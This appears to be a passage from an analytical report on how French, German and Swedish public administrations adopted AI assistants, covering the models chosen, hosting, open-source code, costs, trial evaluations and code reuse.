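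ICCL opposes using language models for this kind of work, and one wrong answer doesn't establish an error rate. Still, the mistake was in the Parliament's own test results, and an outside reader had to point it out. To do this, ICCL needed the Parliament's documents, not the model's weights. It would have needed the documents for an open model too, because the quality of an archive assistant also depends on its search system and archive. ICCL's criticism is not known to have led the Parliament to correct the assistant.

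## The French state's AI assistants

In 2024 the French government's digital directorate, DINUM, offered ministries a set of AI services called Albert, built on open models. In December 2025 it began giving 10,000 civil servants a new main staff assistant, Assistant IA, which instead used a proprietary model from Mistral. The evaluation of Assistant IA went further than the European Commission's published staff studies, because officials timed people at work and had markers grade the results.

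### Albert

Albert is the name of both a chatbot and the service it runs on, Albert API, which lets other programs send questions to a language model. DINUM's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) describes Albert API as using open models on servers certified under SecNumCloud, the French security standard for cloud services that handle sensitive data. The API could also search an administration's own documents for material relevant to a question. A ministry could therefore add AI to software its staff already used without setting up its own servers.

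One of the first users was France Services, a network of local offices where advisers help people with benefits, taxes and other paperwork. The agency that runs the network gave advisers in 35 offices an AI assistant. In its report, DINUM describes a year in which every project "demonstrated its impact", but the only figure it gives for this trial is the number of offices. It doesn't report how often the answers were right, whether advisers dealt with visitors faster, or whether they wanted to keep the tool. The project's team did gather feedback, since DINUM lists an April 2025 session on lessons from this assistant and a similar one for staff who answer labour law questions.

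Another early user, France's online university platform, transcribed 5,500 hours of teaching videos with a tool called Transcr'IA. DINUM estimated the value of this work at €11 million, or €2,000 per hour of video. That is many times the normal price of commercial transcription, so the estimate either includes other benefits or is much too high.

In 2024 the government announced that the Albert chatbot would become the standard tool for all public employees. Two years later, inspectors from the state's finance, social affairs and administration inspectorates found that this roll-out "has not materialised". Their report, *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), describes Assistant IA as a new trial. Albert API continued, and DINUM planned to add Mistral's commercial models to it in 2025 alongside the open ones.

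The published record doesn't show that the open models were too weak. Without results from the France Services trial, nobody outside the project can tell whether the problem was the model, the documents it searched, the program around it or a lack of money. A better model from 2026 might also succeed where one from 2024 struggled.

### Which parts of the Assistant were open

French officials and politicians have sometimes been unclear about whether Mistral's models are open. At a hearing in May 2026, Isabelle Rauch, vice-president of a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence, told the company that its model was open source (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Some of Mistral's models are open source, but the ones the state had agreed to test are not.

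The best evidence on DINUM's partnership with Mistral is the *Convention de délégation de gestion*, a funding agreement that the Ministère de l'économie and DINUM signed on 13 November 2025. Mistral is not a party to the agreement, which describes the partnership's purpose as testing Mistral's "proprietary models" in various government services until June 2026. DINUM agreed to provide an assistant that used the commercial model Mistral Medium V3 or a later version. The models would run on dedicated SecNumCloud servers from Outscale, a subsidiary of the French company Dassault Systèmes.

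The evaluators did not name the exact version that staff used, so this undertaking is the basis for identifying it. Other evidence is consistent with that identification. DINUM's director, Stéphanie Schaer, testified under oath in April 2026 that the state's shared AI base relied on Outscale for computing and on Mistral (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026). Deun announced in *OUTSCALE enriches its offering with Mistral Embed & Mistral Medium* that Mistral Medium was available on Outscale's certified servers.

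Assistant IA's chat program appears to be built on Conversations, an open-source chatbot in DINUM's family of office tools, La Suite numérique, although the description of the code does not mention the Assistant by name. The *suitenumerique / conversations* page of the state's code catalogue, ecosystem.code.gouv.fr, lists Conversations under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code.

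| Part of the Assistant | What DINUM used | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistral Medium 3 or later, under a commercial agreement | Question it through Mistral's services, but not inspect the weights of a proprietary version |
| Chat program | Apparently Conversations, under the MIT licence | Read, correct and reuse the code |
| Hosting | Dedicated SecNumCloud servers from Outscale | Rely on the certification |
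| Web search | Brave Search, a commercial service | Nothing beyond what its owner allows |

This arrangement gives the state considerable control over its data without open weights. Schaer explained that DINUM prefers SecNumCloud for sensitive data because it wants protection from foreign laws that apply across borders. The web search is a possible gap. DINUM's *Guides pratiques* names Brave Search, which an American company owns, as the provider. Search terms presumably leave the certified servers, so an official who searches for the name of a company under investigation could reveal sensitive information even if the document stays in France.

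The state also kept some ability to change supplier. Anyone who installs La Suite numérique's *Conversations* is told to choose their own model provider, and the example settings use Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. Schaer's definition of sovereignty includes being able to replace any component, partly in case a supplier fails financially. An open chat program helps by reducing lock-in, but the state's right to keep using Mistral's model still depends on its contract.

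The open code had attracted modest attention, with 16 forks and 69 open issues (reports of problems or requests for changes) listed in the catalogue. It is unclear from these counts how many of the forks and issues came from people outside government, or whether anyone had checked the program for security flaws.

DINUM's choice of a closed model was consistent with government policy. In a reply to parliament published by the Assemblée nationale, the government said it preferred controlled solutions with sovereign hosting for sensitive uses, and accepted commercial products that met those conditions. Schaer explained that under a February 2026 circular on digital purchasing, officials choose tools based on how well they do the job, their sovereignty and their security. Public bodies should look first to existing products, including shared open-source ones, but a tool doesn't have to be open.

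### How the state evaluated it

The trial ran from December 2025 to June 2026. DITP, the government's directorate for public-service reform, evaluated it with DINUM, the finance and justice ministries, and researchers from several public laboratories. DITP's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) draws on questionnaires, 19 interviews and three group sessions with 33 participants in all.

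DITP sent the questionnaires only to staff of the finance and justice ministries, though people in eight ministries had licences. It reports how many people replied but not how many it asked, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Among finance staff, 1,359 answered the first questionnaire in December, 874 answered in March, and 465 answered the last one in June. If people who lost interest in the tool stopped answering, the later results make it look better than it was.

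The respondents were also unrepresentative of the whole civil service, as DITP itself warns. About 86 per cent belonged to the top grade, category A, 35 per cent managed other people, and only a fifth were new to generative AI.

The questionnaires had no control group. In May, DITP also surveyed 221 finance employees who had not tried the Assistant, but it does not compare their work with that of the testers.

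In a small experiment during the group sessions, some participants replied to a chain of emails unaided and then summarised a six-page document with the Assistant. The others summarised the document unaided and then replied to the emails with the Assistant. Two markers independently graded the results against criteria set in advance.

| Task | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | Mark out of 20 without AI | Mark out of 20 with AI |
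|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to emails | 21 minutes | 19 minutes | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summary of a document | 33 minutes | 28 minutes | 14.15 | 15.43 |

DITP calculates an average saving of 2.5 minutes (about 12 per cent) on the email and 5.4 minutes (about 16 per cent) on the summary. The work also got slightly better marks, so people did not save time by doing worse work.

The gains are plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish them. For each task, DITP compared about 16 people with about 16 others, and the group using the Assistant may have been better at that task anyway. Everyone used the Assistant for their second task, so practice or fatigue may also have affected the results. Assuming individual marks typically varied by 2.5 points, a one-point gap between groups this size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. DITP says the results must not be generalised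 to all public employees.

### What the testers reported

According to DINUM's *L'Assistant*, the 10,000 users sent more than half a million messages and uploaded more than 150,000 documents in six months. Users sent an average of about 50 messages each, or two a week. Half of the finance ministry's respondents used the tool at least once a week, and another 41 per cent at least once a month. Most people therefore used it occasionally, although the average may include a small number of very heavy users.

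About 71 per cent of the uses that DITP classified involved producing something, such as a draft, a translation or a table. Most of the rest were requests for information or advice.

Two-thirds of respondents thought the Assistant saved them time. Of these, 4 per cent estimated the saving at several hours a day, and the rest split roughly evenly between several hours a week and less than an hour a week. DITP calls the saving proven, which is too strong a claim to base on people's own estimates. One manager told the evaluators that the tool saved no time overall because everything still needed checking. A subordinate who drafts a note faster may create more work for the person who approves it, and the questionnaires did not measure the net effect on their combined time.

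Three-quarters of respondents found the Assistant useful for their job, and 65 per cent would recommend it to a colleague. Still, 57 per cent thought other generative AI tools met their needs better. One tester complained that its answers were sometimes rather short and that ChatGPT's were more complete and better organised.

The most common obstacle to using the Assistant was a lack of trust in its answers. Respondents also said they couldn't enter sensitive data, even though protecting data was one of the main reasons for building the tool. Certified hosting helps less if staff aren't allowed to use the Assistant for confidential files, or don't believe they are. In the June questionnaire, 60 per cent of finance respondents named leaks of sensitive or confidential data as a risk of using the Assistant, second only to mistakes, which 76 per cent named.

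Carbon (2026) argued in *L’État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents* that the state had chosen an AI that served its staff poorly. The evaluation supports a weaker criticism. Most respondents found the Assistant useful, but most also believed they could get something better elsewhere.

The trial suggests that a government can provide a reasonably popular tool with an open chat program and certified European hosting, but none of this evidence compares an open model with a closed one. If the Assistant's answers were too short, the cause may have been Mistral's model, DINUM's instructions to it or the chat program. To learn whether an open-weight model would do as well, DINUM could connect one to the same program and give half the staff each model without telling them which they had. The software already allows the switch, so the test would cost little compared with the roll-out.

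### From 10,000 users to a million

Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026) reported that the government opened the Assistant to about a million state employees on 16 June 2026. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said a common assistant would keep France from depending on tools developed by foreign powers, according to Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026). Four days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models.

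The trial was supposed to guide purchasing decisions from the middle of 2026, but the government can hardly have had time to learn from the last questionnaire, which DITP sent out in the same month as the launch. The roll-out was not necessarily a mistake, because in April the inspectors had recommended giving all public employees a secure general-purpose tool. They saw no other quick way to end unregulated use of commercial tools.

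The government also tried to discourage the alternatives. Imperatrice reported in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (2026) that the state was forbidding staff to use tools such as ChatGPT and imposing a French model. DINUM wrote its *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026) that month to give ministries common rules, but the guide has no regulatory force of its own, so the effect of a ban would depend largely on how each ministry enforced it.

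### Duplicated tools and missing evaluation

The administration already had several similar tools when the Assistant was introduced. The armed forces ministry had developed GenIAl, the interior ministry MIrAI and the ecology ministry PIAG, all for general tasks such as summarising and translating. The health insurance system and the public employment service, France Travail, had their own. DINUM had counted 141 AI products in 80 parts of government, and the inspectors considered that list incomplete.

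| Public body | Money committed to AI, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| DINUM | €8.7 million |
| Government departments | €26.2 million |
| France Travail | €18.7 million |

Cunéo and colleagues criticise how ministries divided the total of €53.6 million more than the amount, which is small for a large state. Each ministry decided on its own projects, and no central body coordinated them. Advocates of open source expect shared code to prevent such duplication, since one ministry can reuse what another has written. The French state had offered Albert API to every ministry since 2024, yet the number of separate assistants grew. Some ministries may have had good reasons to build their own, such as the armed forces' need for secrecy. But a right to reuse software saves money only if officials know the software exists and somebody has the authority to ask why they are building another version.

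The inspectors also found that MAREVA 2, the state's method for judging digital projects, leaves out a project's full life cycle, its indirect costs and the cost of expanding it. DINUM had reported revising the method in 2024 to give more weight to usefulness and affordability. Ministries often paid for AI from innovation budgets, which were enough to build a prototype but not to run a service, and the inspectors warned of a "graveyard of proof-of-concepts".

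The evidence of benefit is clearer for some specialised tools. Staff who answer comments from the public through the Services Publics+ programme cut their average response time from 19 days to three after they began using AI to search documents. Other changes may have contributed, but response time is a better measure than staff opinion because it shows how long people waited for a reply.

### When staff prefer an unapproved tool

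In DITP's survey of public employees between January and April 2026, *Perception des agents publics sur l’arrivée de l’IA au travail* (2026), 85 per cent of respondents used AI tools their employer provided, and 55 per cent used chatbots informally on their own initiative. If both figures refer to the same people, at least 40 per cent used both, so many staff who had an official tool still used others.

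Forty-seven per cent of respondents said the performance and quality of the tools provided were holding back AI in their organisation, more than chose any other obstacle. Lack of training came next at 44 per cent, followed by colleagues' reluctance at 39 per cent. Rules against processing personal or other protected data were cited by 30 per cent.

The online survey covered 1,867 people whom DITP describes as already exposed to AI tools, about 84 per cent of them in the top grades. The results therefore can't show how common unofficial use is across the civil service. The report also contains at least one apparent error. Its summary puts the share of respondents who had helped prepare the introduction of their tools at 38 per cent, but the detailed chart gives 62 per cent.

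The inspectors write that unregulated use could involve up to 40 per cent of public officials. That figure is no more representative, because it comes from a 2025 study of local government staff by an association of senior managers. No published survey reliably measures unregulated use across the French state.

Still, the two DITP studies point to a risk that securing the official tool does not reduce. If a tax inspector finds the Assistant's summary of a confidential file too thin and pastes the file into a public chatbot, the certified servers in France no longer protect it. A ministry's data security therefore depends on how much confidential work staff do in the approved tool, as well as on how well that tool is defended.

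In the Assistant's evaluation, 56 per cent of respondents agreed that it had led them to use tools such as ChatGPT less often at work, which is some evidence that it helped. The share could be higher among people who had used such tools, because some of the other respondents may never have done so. But the statement credited the Assistant with the change, which may have encouraged people to agree, and some may have been unwilling to admit to unofficial use. DINUM could check by counting connections from government computers to outside chatbots before and after the roll-out, although this would miss use on personal phones.

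Neither study shows that poor quality causes unofficial use. DITP doesn't report whether the people who complained about the tools were the ones who used unofficial ones. Habit may matter as much, since 81 per cent of respondents to the general survey also used AI in their private lives. But poor quality is a plausible enough cause to affect the choice of model. If a ministry picks a weaker open model because outsiders can inspect it, and staff respond by sending more files to public chatbots, its data may end up less secure. The same would be true of a weak closed model. A ministry should therefore test candidate models on its staff's real tasks before choosing one, and treat the results as part of the security assessment.

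Limiting how much staff can use an approved tool could send them back to free ones, just as poor answers might. In October 2026, La Lettre's *David Amiel cherche à freiner les dépenses des agents de l'État* (2026) reported that the government was considering such limits for public employees because paying by the token was driving up its AI bills. The government had asked DINUM to draw up a policy urgently.

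A self-hosted open-weight model might have a practical advantage here because most of its costs are fixed. If a million employees used the Assistant as often as the testers did, they would send about 100 million messages a year. If one server could answer 19 million a year, that demand would keep five or six servers busy during office hours, which is enough to make self-hosting a realistic alternative to paying by the token. Self-hosting would be worthwhile only if staff found the open model good enough to use.

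## Open models in other European administrations

German authorities, like French ministries, have built several AI assistants that do much the same work. Tiemann and Wachsmann (2026), from a Berlin centre for public-sector IT, compare seven of them in *Nachnutzung generativer KI-Systeme*. The assistants mostly summarise documents, draft text, answer questions and search official files. The study uses published material and interviews with the people running each project, collected until October 2025. It is a good guide to how the systems work technically, but not to how well they serve officials. It also could not fully establish whether the systems check the accuracy of the models' answers.

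Four of the German systems and one from Sweden show how freely authorities combine open and closed parts.

| System | Model | Public code | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIPITZ, German federal government | About 50 to choose from | Not fully open source | Federal servers, or an outside cloud for uncritical work |
| F13, state of Baden-Württemberg | Mistral models | All of it, since July 2025 | The state IT provider's data centre |
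| AIGude, state of Hesse | Mixtral 8x7B, open-weight | None yet; the state plans to release parts | The state's own cloud |
| MUCGPT, city of Munich | GPT-4.1, closed | All of it, under the MIT licence | Microsoft's cloud |
| Eneo, Sundsvall and Ånge in Sweden | Each organisation chooses an open or closed one | All of it, under the AGPL licence | Depends on the model |

Anyone can read and reuse the code of Munich's program, but the program sends questions to a closed American model. Hesse did the reverse, running an open-weight model on its own machines inside a program whose code outsiders could not see. Officials in either place could truthfully say that they used open-source AI.

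### Which data may go to which model

ITZBund, the federal government's IT provider, runs KIPITZ. The finance ministry's installation is approved for documents marked VS-NfD, Germany's lowest classification level. None of the other six systems had that approval. It is the clearest official security assessment of any of these projects, but it covers the handling of restricted documents and does not mean that anyone has searched the models for hidden triggers.

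An authority that wants to join KIPITZ works out with ITZBund how much computing power it will need and pays for the hardware. ITZBund runs the machines and gives the authority a token allowance based on its investment. Tiemann and Wachsmann expect pooling to keep the processors busier, which would help with the main cost problem of self-hosting, but they don't report utilization figures.

The state of North Rhine-Westphalia sorts requests by sensitivity. Its NRW.Genius platform keeps personal and other sensitive data on the state's own servers, allows approved cloud models for ordinary data, and uses Microsoft's cloud for data that needs no protection. Staff can therefore use strong closed models for non-sensitive work, as long as the data is classified correctly.

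Munich forbids its staff to enter personal data in MUCGPT because of the models the assistant currently uses. An official who wants help with a resident's letter therefore has to remove the personal details first or do without the assistant. The open code makes this problem easier to solve, because the city can connect the program to another model by changing its settings. It may already have done so in part, since the study also lists Munich among the users of Mistral's models. Landeshauptstadt München's page *MUCGPT* mentions a choice of models without naming them.

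Hesse's AIGude was the most self-contained system. It used only Mixtral, on five dedicated graphics processors, and the state had no plans to connect outside models. This kept the data under Hesse's control. But Mixtral was nearly two years old when the researchers finished collecting information, and a state that wants newer models has to test and install them itself.

### What F13 costs and what it saves

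F13 is the best-documented German case, partly because members of the state parliament have asked about it. Autarq, a company that contributes to the software, reports in *F13* that state employees could use a prototype from May 2023 and the full product from 2024. The state's innovation laboratory developed F13 with PD, a publicly owned consultancy.

The German AI company Aleph Alpha, an earlier partner, had already left the project. Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2025) names it as the developer of the prototype, and the company now says that the two sides pursued different strategies after that stage. The state continued F13 as an open-source project. An authority that depended completely on its first supplier could not have done that, although the public record doesn't show how much of the prototype the state had to replace.

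Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Verwendung von Haushaltsmitteln* (2026) contains the state government's July 2026 answers to a member's questions about spending and results. Developing F13 cost €755,000 in 2024 and €1.212 million in 2025, and the state had not yet been billed for development in 2026. These figures exclude any spending by other authorities on the shared code and do not list operating costs separately, though the state budget provided an extra €800,000 from 2025 to expand and operate the service.

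The government argues that F13 saves money. It says the most common commercial product would cost about €26 a month for each workstation, and the administration has about 51,500 workstations:

51,500 × €26 = €1,339,000 a month, or about €16 million a year

That bill is hypothetical because it assumes the state would buy a licence for every workstation, whether or not anyone used it. The comparison depends heavily on the number of regular users, but the government gave no user numbers. A licence costs €312 a year, so the 2025 development budget would have paid for about 3,900 licences. With fewer regular users than that, licences would have been cheaper than F13, even before counting F13's servers. If half of the 51,500 workstations had regular users, licences would have cost about €8 million, and F13 would very probably have been the better buy. Police and teachers also use F13, which strengthens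 the state's case.

In the same answer, the government says that staff cannot send sensitive administrative data to commercial cloud services, which rules those services out for most of the administration. If so, the €26 licence is not a real alternative for much of the work, and the main benefit of F13 is that officials can use AI on internal files at all, which is a better argument for it than the saving. The European Commission's research centre gave the same reason for hosting open models.

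The member had also asked about the state's practical experience with F13. The reply describes a growing community, compliance with data-protection law and greater independence from suppliers, and says that F13 helps keep staff from using unapproved tools. It gives no figures for time saved or error rates and no survey results, so after about two years of regular use, the published case for F13 is based on what the state expects it to do.

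### Sundsvall leaves its supplier

In the Swedish case, two municipalities replaced a project. In May 2023, the municipality of Sundsvall wrote that ChatGPT could never be an option for wide use in the public sector. In *Arbetet genomfört, nu skalar vi upp lösningen* (2023), it objected to the model's lack of transparency and to the need for American-owned cloud services.

Sundsvall and its neighbour Ånge then worked with a private company to develop an AI platform called Intric. The tender required the whole solution to be open source. Sundsvalls kommun's *AI-plattformen Intric släppt som öppen källkod* (2024) explains that Sundsvall wanted other municipalities to be able to adopt the platform, and did not want to rely on one supplier for a platform that had to outlast a single contract. The code became public in November 2024.

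Ten months later, the two municipalities left Intric and continued under a new name, Eneo, as Sundsvalls kommun announced on 25 September 2025. Intric is still on the market, but Sundsvalls kommun's *AI-plattformen Eneo* describes it as a supplier-controlled product that the public sector no longer develops. The company seems to have done well, since it says it has helped more than 80 institutions adopt AI.

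This is close to the kind of fork Baker describes, and the clause in the tender probably made it possible. A municipality that had only rented the service would have had to follow the supplier or start again. Sundsvall and Ånge had also helped develop the platform, so they had some of the knowledge they needed to continue.

They now have to maintain Eneo. A copy of the project's GitHub page from February 2026 lists 276 recorded changes and 14 contributors. The page credits the company for its early work, and some of the 14 may have worked there before the split, so the number doesn't show how many people maintain the code today.

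The same page says that a user's data "never leaves your environment", and the next line lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft's Azure and a local model as options. The claim is true only of the local model. Sundsvall's 2023 objections would apply to the other three almost unchanged.

### A warning from an older Swedish project

Eneo's developers name Open ePlatform, a Swedish program for online municipal services, as their inspiration. Open ePlatform has more than 180 customers and is very successful by that measure. Linåker and Persson are more critical of it in *Municipal collaboration on Open Source Software*, even though Persson works for Sundsvall, the municipality that championed the project.

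A supplier turned Open ePlatform into a product with a fixed price, which made it easy for municipalities to buy. But the supplier kept the development process and important documentation and infrastructure private, and years of shortcuts in the code made it hard for anyone else to contribute. People raised this concern in 2016, and reports repeated it in 2019 and 2022, but Linåker and Persson found that nobody had acted on it. The municipalities had a legal right to change the program but lacked the technical knowledge to do so.

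Open ePlatform met the usual definition of open-source software throughout, but the public-scrutiny argument barely applied to it. Although it had many customers, few people outside the supplier could have found or corrected a flaw.

Eneo's organisers seem to have learned from this. A user association of public bodies sets the project's priorities, and Sundsvalls kommun's *Eneo* (2025) promises to publish the development plan in full. But the project's forum and chat accept only people with a government or municipal email address. An independent security researcher can read the code and report a problem on GitHub, but cannot join the discussion among the people who run the system.

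### Who has reused the code

Other authorities have adopted some of the published code. The evidence ranges from working installations to copies that may never have served anyone.

| Original | Who reused it | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| F13 | German Foreign Office | Runs a copy in regular use on its PLAIN platform |
| F13 | Hesse | Builds some of AIGude's components on F13's |
| F13 | Saarland | Pilot project |
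| MUCGPT | Stuttgart | Uses Munich's program |
| Plain-language tool from the Swiss canton of Zurich | Munich | Part of MUCGPT |
| Eneo | Sambruk, an association of Swedish municipalities | Holds a copy of the code |

The Swiss example is small, but it shows one administration reusing another's code across a border. MUCGPT can rewrite official prose in simple language, a function based on work by the canton's administration, according to openCode's *MUCGPT* (2026). Munich did not have to invent the method, and Stuttgart presumably received it with the rest of the program.

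Sambruk's copy of *Eneo* is the weakest evidence in the table, because an organisation can copy a project on GitHub with one click, for example to keep a backup. The copy's page shows 144 recorded changes, about half as many as the original had in February 2026. Either the copy lacked later work or the page was captured before that date. In both cases, the page doesn't show that a municipality uses the copy.

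In Hesse, reusing software reduced duplication but did not prevent it. A question in the Hessischer Landtag, the state's parliament, described F13 as an assistant that other states should be able to reuse. Hesse still built its own system, using some of F13's components as a starting point. This saved some programming, but the state also had to pay for a separate product with its own servers, tests and support.

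Tiemann and Wachsmann think such parallel projects are almost unavoidable while the technology changes so fast. A single national platform seems unrealistic to them, and they prefer standard connections that let one authority use another's components. That is sensible, although their information came largely from project managers, who are unlikely to suggest closing their own projects.

They also show that the cost of reuse is mostly paperwork. Before an authority can use an assistant, it needs documents on data protection, IT security and sometimes the AI Act. Munich supplies none of these with MUCGPT because, it says, each user's circumstances differ. F13's team lists the documents an authority needs and plans to publish templates. A small town can download either program for free, but it still needs someone who can write, or at least adapt, a data-protection assessment.

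Sharing a service avoids much of this work. Hamburg's assistant, LLMoin, already serves several states and municipalities through the public IT company Dataport, and Hamburg gives them its documents to adapt. LLMoin is not fully open source, and in October 2025 it relied entirely on OpenAI's closed models in Microsoft's cloud. It has become one of the most widely shared German systems mainly because other authorities don't have to run it themselves. Open models and published code contributed little. Baden-Württemberg also plans to offer F13 as a shared service, which would give customers the same convenience and let them take the code elsewhere if they were dissatisfied.

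Germany's public code platform, openCode, reports more than 1,900 projects and over 5,000 users from more than 700 administrative organisations. These figures give a misleading impression of how much reuse there is, because they count published projects and registered accounts. The number of projects that more than one authority runs would be a more useful figure.

### Who reports flaws and sends corrections

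MUCGPT has the best public data for counting outside contributions. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / it-at-m / mucgpt issue stats* records how many problems people reported and changes they proposed up to about November 2024, roughly six months after the repository appeared. GitHub labels each author by their connection to the project, which allows a rough count of outsiders.

| Activity up to about November 2024 | Count |
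|---|---|
| Issues | 27, from 6 authors |
| Issues from people with no recorded tie to the project | 3 |
| Proposed changes to the code | 150, from 5 authors |
| Proposed changes from automated accounts | 122 |
| Proposed changes that the project accepted | 66 |

The 150 proposed changes are weak evidence of a lively community, because automated accounts made more than four-fifths of them. Such accounts mostly suggest newer versions of the components a program uses, which is useful for security but isn't public scrutiny. People proposed only 28 changes, and nearly all of the 150 came from accounts that had already contributed. Apparent outsiders opened only three issues in six months. Those issues may have been valuable, but even they could have come from city employees who had not yet contributed any code.

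The project had attracted little more attention by April 2025, when Ecosyste.ms recorded 28 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and one copy held by another account.

A later check had a similar result. The list of MUCGPT releases on openCode from 28 January to 9 March 2026 contains 12 accepted changes. All 12 came from branches (separate working versions) within the city's own GitHub organisation, whereas an outsider would normally submit a change from their own copy. Five of the branch names begin with "copilot", which suggests that GitHub's AI programming assistant wrote at least part of those changes. The list shows only changes that immediately preceded a release, so it could miss outside contributions made in between.

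F13 has a broader group of contributors. Autarq lists itself, Saarland, PD, the innovation laboratory, and the police and education ministry of the state that owns F13. Saarland and Autarq are the clearest outsiders. Saarland plans to give any new modules back to the shared project, according to Peter's company blog post *F13 in Saarland*.

Larger contributions to F13 go through a formal review. Contributors discuss their ideas with the lead developer at a fortnightly meeting, and two boards that meet every three weeks decide on requirements and technical design. The project also automatically checks for changes in component licences. The review process is slower than accepting code from strangers, but offers some protection against an attack like the one on XZ.

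Most of the known outside work on F13 adds features. Autarq, for instance, has been building a component that lets the assistant carry out tasks in several steps and prompts an official for approval along the way. The documented contributions to F13, MUCGPT and Eneo include no case of an outsider finding a security flaw that the project then fixed. Researchers usually report such flaws privately, so some fixes may have left no obvious trace. Still, the record so far is much stronger evidence that open code helps authorities share development costs than that outsiders make it secure.

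Scrutiny may be more effective for the components these systems share than for the systems themselves. All seven German systems use the open-source program Keycloak to manage logins, and many use the same tools for connecting to models and storing documents. Companies and governments around the world depend on Keycloak, so many more people have a reason to examine it than to examine MUCGPT. But one serious flaw in it could expose all seven systems at once. Tiemann and Wachsmann recommend regular security reviews of critical components. The seven authorities could pay for these reviews together, much as the Linux Foundation organised joint funding for OpenSSL after Heartbleed.

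### Measured and expected results

A German university made one of the few direct comparisons of an open model with a closed one. Its UNIgpt service offered both kinds to staff and students. EUNIS's *Building UNIgpt*, a presentation from October 2024, reports 5,822 users since May, including 2,431 employees. Half of the users preferred the answers of Llama 3.1 Nemotron, an open-weight model, to those of OpenAI's latest flagship at the time.

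The presenters took this as a sign that open models were catching up with commercial ones and sometimes overtaking them. One would expect a result of 50 per cent if the two models were equally good or if users couldn't tell them apart, so it is better evidence of catching up than of overtaking. Its weight depends on how many answers people compared and whether they knew which model had written them. Both models are also long out of date. In the university's early tests, models were less safe in German than in English, which is a good reason for any authority to test safeguards in its own language.

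The table separates what somebody has counted or observed from what the people behind each system expect.

| System | Counted or observed | Expected or claimed | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIPITZ | About 50 models; one installation approved for restricted documents | Busier shared servers; later use by states and towns | In regular use, October 2025 |
| F13 | Development cost of €1.97 million over two years; reuse by the Foreign Office and Hesse | Licence savings of €1.3 million a month; less use of unapproved tools | In use by the administration, police and teachers, July 2026 |
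| AIGude | One open-weight model on five processors | Faster and more accurate research; about 1,000 testers | Pilot, October 2025 |
| MUCGPT | Reuse in Stuttgart; 3 of 27 issues from apparent outsiders | Faster and more reliable routine work | Version 1.2, April 2026 |
| Eneo | Continued after the split from Intric; 14 contributors | Development that follows public needs; a fully public plan | Active, February 2026 |
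| UNIgpt | 5,822 users; half preferred the open model | Open models overtaking closed ones in some areas | In use, October 2024 |

Most entries in the second column count money, activity or installations. Only the university's figure concerns the quality of answers, and none shows whether officials worked faster or made fewer mistakes. In October 2024, two parties on Munich's council wanted the IT department to rate the city's needs for AI by their benefit to residents and staff. Landeshauptstadt München's *KI nachhaltig in der Stadt verankern* (2025) records the response. Rating projects in advance helps a council decide what to fund, but someone still has to check the results afterwards.

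Published accounts also tend to make the systems they describe look better than they are. Suppose 40 towns try an assistant that on average makes no difference. Work will speed up in some of them anyway, perhaps because a vacancy has been filled or a busy season has ended. If ten of those towns publish a success story and the other 30 publish nothing, a reader will find ten successes and no failures. Companies that sell services around the software and project managers describing their own work add to this bias. The Intric split is public largely because Sundsvall had a successor to announce. A town that just stopped using an assistant would have had less reason to write about it.

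The German and Swedish projects can't represent the rest of Europe either, because the costs and results of other countries' projects may be quite different. Poland has a family of Polish-language models called PLLuM, the Netherlands has been developing a national model called GPT-NL, and Estonia's Bürokratt project provides chatbots for public services.

If the 40 towns introduced the assistant in random order, those still waiting would serve as a comparison group, showing what happened to the work without it. A state that extends F13 to its offices in stages could use the same method at little extra cost if it measured the same tasks in every office from the start.

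Comparing open models with closed ones would be easier still. In October 2025 Hesse was using Mixtral for much the same office work that Munich did with GPT-4.1. The two authorities could have blind-tested both systems on the same few hundred public documents. F13, MUCGPT and Eneo can all switch models, so a group of authorities could repeat the test with each new model and share the results along with the code.
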